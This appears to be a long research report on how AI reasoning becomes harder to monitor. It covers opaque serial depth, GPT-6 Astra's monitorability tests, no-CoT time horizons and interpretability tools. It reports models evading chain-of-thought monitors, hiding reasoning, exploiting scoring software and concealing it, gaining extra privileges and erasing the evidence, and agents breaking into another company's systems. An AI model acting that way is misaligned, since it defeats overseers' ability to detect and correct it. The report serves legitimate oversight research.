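### Agents that exchange activations

Developers increasingly run several copies of a model on one job. These agents now usually write to each other in text, which a monitor can read. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes three ways they could communicate without text. One agent could send its activations directly to another, agents could share a memory that stores activations, or one agent could receive part of another's cache.

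The bank might use one agent to read the applicant's statements and another to make the recommendation. If the first agent writes "income stable, two missed payments in March", a monitor can compare that summary with the statements. The first agent could instead hand over its cache, which lets the second start from the finished processing without rereading the statements. The second agent may also pick up details that a summary would leave out. But the monitor then has no message to check, and nobody can tell whether the details passed on included the applicant's postcode.

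Memory raises the same problem over a longer period. Some agents already keep written notes from one task to the next. An agent that stored activations instead could build on them for months, and its conclusions about a customer might rest on a long chain of earlier processing it never put into words.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) suspect that deeply recurrent models, which reason in activations, would be easy to connect to each other, even though building one may take a great deal of research and engineering.

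### Opaque serial depth

All of these designs let a model compute more between one readable point and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth to measure how much more. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark the points that a person can read, such as the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not go through a readable point.

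Only operations that must run one after another count toward depth. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 10 steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. A model can therefore process a thousand things in parallel with little added depth. Planning several moves ahead adds more depth, because each move depends on the one before it.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a table of every possible input and answer would do the job with very little depth. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit in practice, so researchers calculate an upper bound on its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

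The absolute depth figures depend on what counts as a simple operation. For Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model in the same family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more powerful operations, got 1,954. They therefore recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

Suppose the developer that supplies the bank has an ordinary model with 100 layers. If the developer had it run the middle 40 layers three times, each token would pass through 30 + (40 × 3) + 30 = 180 layers. If the developer instead had it take 500 continuous thoughts before writing anything, those thoughts would pass through 500 × 100 = 50,000 layers. These figures count layers instead of single operations, which is accurate enough for a comparison. The last column of the table shows how much each version would have to write to do a calculation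 that needs 50,000 consecutive layers.

| Version of the model | Most layers in a row without readable text | Tokens needed for 50,000 layers of consecutive work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 layers | 100 | 500 |
| Middle 40 layers run three times | 180 | About 280 |
| 500 continuous thoughts | About 50,000 | None before the answer |

Sheffield and colleagues give a rule of thumb for turning layers into operations in a standard transformer:

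depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. With 8,192 activations per token and a text of 262,144 tokens, each layer contributes (4 × 13) + 18 + 17 = 87 operations. The three versions then have depths of 8,700, 15,660 and about 4.35 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, so the looped version would still be within the range of those models.

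The looped model differs from the ordinary one only in degree. It can do 1.8 times as much computation before it has to write a token, so at best it needs a little over half as many tokens. But a calculation twice as long still takes twice as many tokens, so the hardest problems still leave the longest trace. Ordinary models also get deeper as developers make them bigger. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will grow by about 22 per cent a year if current trends continue, which would take an ordinary model from 100 to 180 layers in about three years.

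The continuous-thought model is fundamentally different because its text doesn't have to get longer as problems get harder. Its developer could double the depth of computation by allowing 1,000 thoughts instead of 500, without adding any text. The argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning would no longer apply. Any reasoning still in the text would be there only because the model tends to write it out.

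A looped model can also cross this line, either by running many more loops or by using a memory-saving method that Geiping and colleagues tried with Huginn. In this method, the loops share a fixed number of cache slots. With 16 slots, the seventeenth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. When the model moves on to the next token, its first loop looks up the earlier token and finds the result of that token's seventeenth loop. A late result has then reached an early stage of processing without passing through the text, and this can happen again at every token. Sheffield and colleagues note that the depth of such a model grows in proportion to the length of the text. The model still has to produce tokens, but they could be any tokens. To establish a looped model's depth, an outsider therefore needs to know how its cache works as well as how many loops it runs.

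### What the measure misses

A model's depth limits what it can do without writing, and models differ in how much of their depth they use. Developers can train a model to compress several written steps into one forward pass, which shortens its chain of thought without changing its depth. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies could also test how well their models perform with no chain of thought, and track whether that ability grows faster than the models' overall ability.

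The measure can also give false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has an unusually high depth for its design. Each of its 61 layers rescales a small table of numbers twice, and each rescaling takes about 100 consecutive operations, for a total of about 12,200 (100 × 2 × 61). The rescaling handles only 16 numbers at a time and uses nothing the model has learned, so the model could not form a hidden plan there. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their version of the measure.

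A model's depth depends on which points count as readable. Counting DiffusionGemma's vectors as unreadable gives it a depth of up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma model it is based on, while counting them as readable gives 23,571, or 1.1 times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice to whoever makes the calculation. Sheffield and colleagues propose counting a point as readable if the model first learned to produce human-readable material there, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or trained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else.

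Under that rule, DiffusionGemma's vectors are opaque, but a chain of thought that has drifted into gibberish during training still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule so that a company can work out the depth before it trains a model and consider it when deciding what to build. As a result, a low depth does not guarantee legible reasoning. Even legible text may not explain much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable intermediate result is only a snapshot of the computation, and that diffusion models might keep a low depth while losing the step-by-step account that a chain of thought often gives.

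Groups of agents are the hardest case. If each of 100 agents reads a different part of a case file and passes its cache to one more agent, the longest path may be only about twice that of a single model. Yet the last agent can draw on the work of all the others, and no monitor has seen any of that work in writing. Redwood Research warns that sharing caches could permit hidden communication with only a small increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the total computation in a group of models connected by anything other than readable text.

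### What is in use and what is still research

At least one frontier model appears to use recurrent depth, though the public evidence is thin. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report by the news site The Information, based on one anonymous source, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report and said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, Astra is much closer to the 180-layer model in the example than to the one with continuous thoughts, although researchers dispute how reassuring that is.

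Some open models have made smaller changes of this kind. Kimi-K3 has layers that carry a running summary of earlier tokens forward as activations. Its true depth is only moderately higher than that of an ordinary transformer of the same size. Although the summary passes through every token in turn, which might suggest unlimited depth, a circuit could compute it mostly in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues still consider this design somewhat concerning.

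DiffusionGemma is a released product, but it is based on a 26-billion-parameter model, which is small compared with frontier systems. The published work on Coconut and CODI described here uses models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer, as does the work on the full-bandwidth transformer. Redwood Research says companies are beginning to explore agents that communicate in activations, but does not name a company that has deployed them. These architectures could still be in wider use, because the companies with the most capable models mostly keep their designs secret.

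Of the research designs, the full-bandwidth transformer would probably be the easiest to adopt. It can be built from a partly trained ordinary model, costs almost nothing extra to run, and still produces normal text for customers. Adopting it would also change the legibility of a model's reasoning in kind, not just in degree. Researchers don't yet know whether its advantage holds in models hundreds of times larger.

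## How much legibility frontier models have lost, and why

In September 2026, concern about unreadable reasoning spread from research models to a frontier product, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. As far as outsiders can tell, Astra does not reason in neuralese, though much of the early argument was about whether it does. But OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra's written reasoning gives a monitor substantially less information than its predecessor's did, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

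### The first week of September

On Tuesday 1 September, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it has to write a token. Amir Efrati, who wrote the article, added that the effect was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra. Some people at OpenAI and other companies were concerned about what would happen if developers pushed the technique further. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the episode, collects many of the reactions.

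Most were alarmed. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Hashim quotes, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. He mainly feared that a developer would next scale up the hidden reasoning until the model wrote almost nothing. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project pointed out that his group's scenario *AI 2027*, which many had thought too fast, did not have neuralese arriving until March 2027.

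OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the story by saying that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one step. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write out much of any long calculation.

Larsen called this great news. Another researcher, who posts as xuan, had argued from the start that a few loops are much like a few more layers. Xuan would have worried only if Astra did something like 100 forward passes' worth of computation per token.

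Others were less reassured, because OpenAI could still build its next model with greater depth. The figure is also hard to check, because OpenAI released GPT-4 without details of its architecture, so outsiders cannot convert "a factor of two" into a number of layers.

In the system card, which followed on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with previous models, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Three days later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing" and called for shared limits on further development. OpenAI began rolling Astra out to selected customers the next day.

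### What OpenAI measured

On OpenAI's monitorability tests, even a monitor that read everything did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths. This is partly because Astra writes less, which leaves a monitor with less evidence.

*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitorability remained almost perfect on some tests and fell mainly on tests of destructive actions, covert side tasks and health questions. The commentary suggests that Astra may write less where its reasoning could count against it. It also raises the simpler possibility that some of these tasks need no written reasoning.

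There is also some evidence that the text itself has become harder to read. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote that AISI had found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". He gave no figures. Most other measurements concern what the text contains, not whether a person can follow it.

Controllability changed the most. Every model had done badly on it in OpenAI's tests in March. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

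Comparing texts of similar length understates the practical difference, because Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought, which are easier to control.

A modest change in reliability can produce a large change in this score. Suppose a chain of thought has 50 sentences and the model is equally likely to slip in each. A model that slips in about 7.8 per cent of sentences would then score 1.7 per cent, one that slips in about 3.6 per cent would score 16.1 per cent, and one that slips in about 1 per cent would score 60.9 per cent. Astra's score is 36 times that of GPT-5.5, but under these assumptions GPT-5.5's error rate per sentence is only about eight times Astra's.

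This control did not extend to making the reasoning more informative. A monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's hacking when a prompt asked the model to be less monitorable than when a prompt asked it to be more monitorable, but asking for more monitorability did not seem to raise the share. If the bank's model behaved the same way, the bank could not fix the problem by telling it to mention every factor that influenced a loan decision.

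OpenAI and AISI both found that recent models told to evade monitoring succeeded more often than earlier ones, mainly on simpler tasks.

This makes OpenAI's favourable results for Astra harder to interpret. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Better behaviour could explain this, but so could reasoning that contains less for the monitor to flag. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes a similar objection to several of the card's alignment results that depend on reading the chain of thought. The objection is weaker where actions alone reveal the misbehaviour, and action-only monitors reportedly did better on Astra than on Sol.

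### How much a model can do without writing

Controllability measures what a model can keep out of its reasoning text, while a no-CoT time horizon measures how much the model can do without writing any.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes "Think Fast", a study they did with 18 colleagues. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding, puzzles and scheming. They used prompts and restricted the form of the answer, often to a single token, so that the models couldn't write out any reasoning first.

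The difficulty of each question was the time a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. The researchers had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, so some of the human times are themselves a model's guesses. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a ln t + b)))

Here t is the human time in minutes, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so a is negative. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which a ln t + b = 0.

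GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a wide uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. To check this without relying on human times, the researchers counted the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. On that scale, GPT-5.5 could skip about 1,500 tokens of reasoning, and the doubling time was 437 days.

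The length of software tasks that models could complete doubled about twice as fast with written reasoning as without it. Most gains since GPT-4 came from reasoning that models wrote down, which was good for monitoring.

Ward and colleagues thought 3 minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but was probably too short for complex, long-term scheming. They measured ability and did not claim that models were hiding reasoning in practice.

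Astra then scored too high for the method to work properly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a rerun of 37 of the benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. If a model solves nearly all the short tasks and the suite has few long ones, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

To get a usable curve, the researchers added 10 imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. As a second approach, they removed the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied. AISI had made its own estimate before the release, using only mathematics, and published another in December.

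| Model and test | 50 per cent no-CoT horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, "Think Fast" | 3 minutes | 50 seconds to 62 minutes |
| Astra, short-answer benchmarks only | 2.5 hours | From 13 minutes to beyond what the tasks can measure |
| Astra, with the imaginary long tasks | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Astra, without benchmarks that no longer discriminate | 9 minutes | Not given |
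| Astra, AISI mathematics test, September | 30 minutes | Not given |
| Astra, AISI mathematics test, December | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Earlier models, AISI mathematics test, December | At most about 6 minutes | Not given |

The researchers behind the rerun settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, and thought 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Their median estimate varied from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on how many imaginary benchmarks they added and how long the tasks were. A reader objected that the imaginary failures had no basis in the data, since the fitted curve implied that Astra would sometimes succeed on very long tasks. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to mostly solved tasks provides very little information, and that Astra still failed many short puzzles.

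Including the imaginary tasks affects the 80 per cent horizon much less, raising it from 60 seconds to 1.5 minutes. Without them, the fitted slope a was −0.276, which means a task must be about 150 times shorter for Astra's success rate to rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

For the bank, the shorter figure is more relevant. If a loan officer needs 20 minutes to check an application, a model like Astra might manage the same work without writing out its reasoning about half the time, assuming that loan files resemble these tests. A bank needs a much higher success rate, so the affordability calculation would probably still appear in the text. But the model could probably take the applicant's postcode into account without writing it down, because that takes only seconds, well within even the 80 per cent horizon.

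Astra's raw accuracy is the simplest evidence that something changed. Without written reasoning, the model did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 28 to 92 per cent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and from 34 to 78 per cent on chess problems, but only from 25 to 31 per cent on Sudoku. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers gave Astra a different prompt, telling it to answer immediately, and sampled each answer only once.

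Some of these gains could come from memorization. AISI warned in September that its estimate might be inflated by contamination, because Astra might have seen the test questions during training. AISI also had little time for its analysis. The rerun supports AISI's estimate with other tasks, and "Think Fast" keeps its datasets private to prevent contamination, although some of their components, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were already public. Memorization is a less convincing explanation for Astra's perfect score on chains of up to 10 lookups, where each lookup depends on the one before.

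A small follow-up experiment suggests that Astra can also use text that contains no information about the problem. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics from 77 per cent to about 89 per cent, because the extra text gave the model more positions at which to compute. Its scores on most other tasks improved little or not at all, and one fell.

These horizons also don't limit what a monitor can miss. OpenAI inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write innocent-looking notes that help with a task without stating its purpose. The bank's model could list the applicant's address among the facts of the case, as any loan officer would, and use it improperly several hundred tokens later.

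### Capability or architecture?

OpenAI says monitorability dropped mostly because Astra is a more capable model. Tomek Korbak, a researcher there, ruled out direct training pressure on the chain of thought and architecture changes as causes, citing the fact that controllability had risen over several model generations along with the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. OpenAI accepts that recurrent depth had some effect on monitorability but calls it minor.

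The main argument against this is that the drop is too large. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress alone would have given Astra a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes. The "Think Fast" trend, in which the horizon doubles every 373 days, gives an even lower figure. GPT-5.5's 3-minute horizon would have grown to about 4 minutes five months later, and to less than 6 even at the fastest doubling time in the study's range. On the same trend, Ward and colleagues had expected about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030.

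I would not lean on the exact size of that gap.

GPT-5.5's range alone runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, which covers Astra's entire range. AISI's mathematics test is better evidence because it measures Astra and earlier models on the same scale. The best result on that test rose from about 6 minutes to about 40.

A jump above the trend still doesn't show that looping caused it. If Pachocki's figure is right, looping at most doubled the number of consecutive steps Astra can take compared with GPT-4, which seems too little to explain a sevenfold rise on its own. But a small increase in depth can have a large effect. Going from eight lookups in a row to ten, for example, can take a model from failing every problem that needs ten to solving them all. Astra improved most on serial tasks like these, where looping should help most, although better pretraining could also have produced those gains.

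In November, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. OpenAI used no-CoT ability and controllability as proxies for monitorability, and described both as imperfect.

The study's measure of pretraining is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before any later training:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p(correct next token))

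Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiled further evidence of this relationship. Developers aim to lower perplexity in pretraining, so this part of the problem results from ordinary progress. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

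That supports OpenAI's side of the dispute, but the same study found that some architectural changes also improve no-CoT reasoning. Architecture therefore can't be ruled out as a cause in general, and the study's summary gives no figure for how much it contributed in Astra. Comparing looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity could separate the two explanations. If the looped models reason better without writing out their steps, the loops add something beyond better prediction. draganover argues that loops can do this, and wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' no-CoT horizons relate to their perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

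Capability is a weaker explanation for the rise in controllability. In March, OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their chains of thought. Korbak reported that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both raise controllability, so training methods may have changed between the March result and Astra's.

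One possible cause, according to Pachocki, is that reasoning models now work in settings where their reasoning mixes with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that the training data may also now contain many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought. Neither explanation has been publicly tested. A third possible cause is accidental grading of the chain of thought. OpenAI has admitted doing this with several earlier models, but it found no clear loss of monitorability in those cases.

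A developer's options depend on the cause of the lost legibility. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls OpenAI's explanation the worst case, since a company can remove a loop or correct a training mistake but will not stop making its models more capable. The November evidence supports this pessimism more for no-CoT ability than for controllability. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs.

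### The UK institute's warning and its follow-up

AISI had expected a decline before Astra appeared. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (May 2026), drew on a literature review, the Institute's own analysis, and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. It examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations, the form in which it stores memories, and training that encourages it to be honest. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes.

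This forecast rested largely on expert judgement. The Institute then tracked several of the properties in its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) and the technical report behind it found that many were weakening. Taylor and colleagues wrote that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

The December figure of 40 minutes for Astra comes from this work. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that the times are estimates of how long a student strong at competition mathematics would take to solve the problems. They don't measure how long Astra takes, or how well it would do on half an hour of office work.

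The Institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that models have less control over their reasoning as it gets longer. It also means that long agent tasks, where a hidden plan could do the most damage, remain easier to monitor in this respect than short ones. The Institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

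### Claude, Gemini and open-weight models

The evidence about Astra is unusually detailed because OpenAI published it. Data for other developers are less complete, and AISI's September chart of no-CoT horizons left out Claude and Gemini.

Before Astra, Anthropic's models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's. The technology site Greverse reports that in the March tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its chain of thought 2.7 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Claude followed similar instructions about its final answers 61.9 per cent of the time. These figures are averages over a whole test suite, so they are not directly comparable with Astra's 60.9 per cent, which covers only chains of thought of a certain length.

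*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra has caught up with Claude. It suggests that Claude's earlier lead may have come from Anthropic accidentally training on the chain of thought. It also notes that Claude Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1 under one of two prompts. The later model should have had more if control depended only on capability, which is another reason to look at training choices as well as scale.

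Comparable figures for Google's Gemini models are hard to find. The depth calculations for Google's open Gemma models don't show how much of Gemini's reasoning is missing from its text.

Open-weight models should be the easiest to study, since anyone can run them and read their raw reasoning, but the published controllability results mostly cover older or smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 0.1 per cent in the March tests. Some developers of open-weight models reward the chain of thought directly during training, which OpenAI tries to avoid. This can damage the chain of thought even in a model with a low controllability score.

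## Reading a model's internal computation

When developers can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning, they can still save the model's activations. These include whatever is missing from the chain of thought, but they are unlabeled numbers.

Interpretability researchers have built several kinds of tool for reading them, which the bank would need its developer to run.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one thing chosen in advance. Suppose the developer wants to detect when an applicant's neighbourhood has influenced a recommendation. It runs a set of loan files with and without the address and notes where the recommendation changes. It then trains the probe on the activations from those runs. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

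score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To find errors, the developer tests the probe on files it has not seen. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen file where the neighbourhood mattered scores higher than a randomly chosen file where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A probe can learn a shortcut. If most of the affected training files came from one city, the probe may have learned to detect the city, in which case it will fail on files from elsewhere. A probe for the address itself would show even less, because any model that reads an address probably represents it somewhere, whether or not the address affects the decision. Aswal and colleagues distinguish between information that an observer can extract from activations and information that the model uses.

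### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only features that researchers chose to look for, while a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of features in advance. Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises this as the idea that a model represents more features than it has numbers in each activation, so the features overlap and each number is part of many features.

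The autoencoder tries to separate the features. It is a small network that describes an activation using a few entries from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from those entries. A common version of its training minimises

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × total strength of the active features

A larger λ forces it to use fewer features. The output is a short list of active features, each with a strength. A person or another model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

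Researchers can detect a poor reconstruction from the error term, and they can test a feature's label by strengthening or suppressing the feature and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. A missing feature is harder to notice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. One of the model's habits was to add chocolate to recipes. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring software, so researchers could use it to identify the habit but not the motive behind it.

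### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing works backwards from a model's answer to a particular prompt and estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of features joined by weighted arrows.

Anthropic used a graph of Claude Opus 4.6's internal features to investigate why the model sometimes ignored its tools. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The graph showed that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. A feature for "ends in 91" from that earlier calculation outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

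The arrows are estimates based on how the output responds to very small changes, and they can be wrong about the effects of large ones. Removing the "ends in 91" feature and running the model again would be a direct test. Each graph covers only one output, so explaining a refusal letter could take many graphs.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation from one token at one layer and generates a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and produces an estimate of the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a text from which the activation can be recovered must contain much of its information.

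They measure this as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

After learning from summaries of ordinary text, the NLAs produce descriptions that capture about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation. Further training raises this to 60 to 80 per cent. A description that captures 70 per cent still misses 30 per cent, which could include the part an auditor cares about.

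The score could be high even if the text were false or unreadable, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

False statements are a bigger problem. An NLA's output for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. A reader can catch this by checking the passage. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. But these checks work only for statements about the input. If the output states that the model suspects it is being tested, a reader has no passage to check that against.

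Researchers can test such a claim by editing the description. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a line of code rewarding even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Odd answers became much more common, which is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

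Longer training does not reliably make NLAs more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen instead trained the verbalizer on how well its text narrows down the range of possible activations, which curbed the increase in three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training improved accuracy, but doing it for longer made the descriptions vague.

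An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and generates an answer. This is useful when an auditor already has a suspicion, but the oracle can base a false answer on the question itself. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a false explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10 per cent. An auditor can check for such errors by asking the same question in several ways and including cases with known answers.

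### Finding a concept is easier than explaining a decision

NLAs can reveal things a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. The model identified the writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. The bank's model might similarly infer an applicant's background from her letter without stating it, and an NLA might expose the inference.

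Showing that the inference changed the decision would be much harder. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could detect when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Results stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their design changes helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this in *Would this change your answer?* They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

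The researchers then gave another AI agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. Agents with these tools predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. This held for two target models and for agents from three developers. The tools' output usually included both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the NLA's output in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

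The agents could read activations but not alter them, so they could not run the strongest interpretability experiments. The result is still discouraging for the applicant, because her question is of the same kind. A tool might show that the model represented both her neighbourhood and a high risk of default without showing whether one led to the other.

The same tools had done better in earlier audits. An AI auditor using an NLA could discover that the altered Haiku model was exploiting its scoring software, even without access to the training data. But researchers had planted that behaviour with special training, and Karvonen and colleagues question whether success in detecting planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

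### What companies and governments asked for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the best-known goal for this research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027 and compared the long-term aim to a brain scan. He also urged other developers to invest more in the field.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes models hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. It did not say how reliable the resulting tools should be.

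By late 2026, interpretability had become part of some safety audits. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLAs described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian. NLAs showed that, well before answering, the model had inferred that the user spoke Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated into English.

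These discoveries are useful, but they don't show that Amodei's goal is within reach. To know whether a detector is reliable, researchers need to know what share of problems it catches, and they can't calculate that from a list of successes, which leaves out the problems nobody found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses that researchers then test in other ways. OpenAI was still at an earlier stage in September, when Astra's system card listed activation monitoring among the alternatives to CoT monitoring that the company was investigating.

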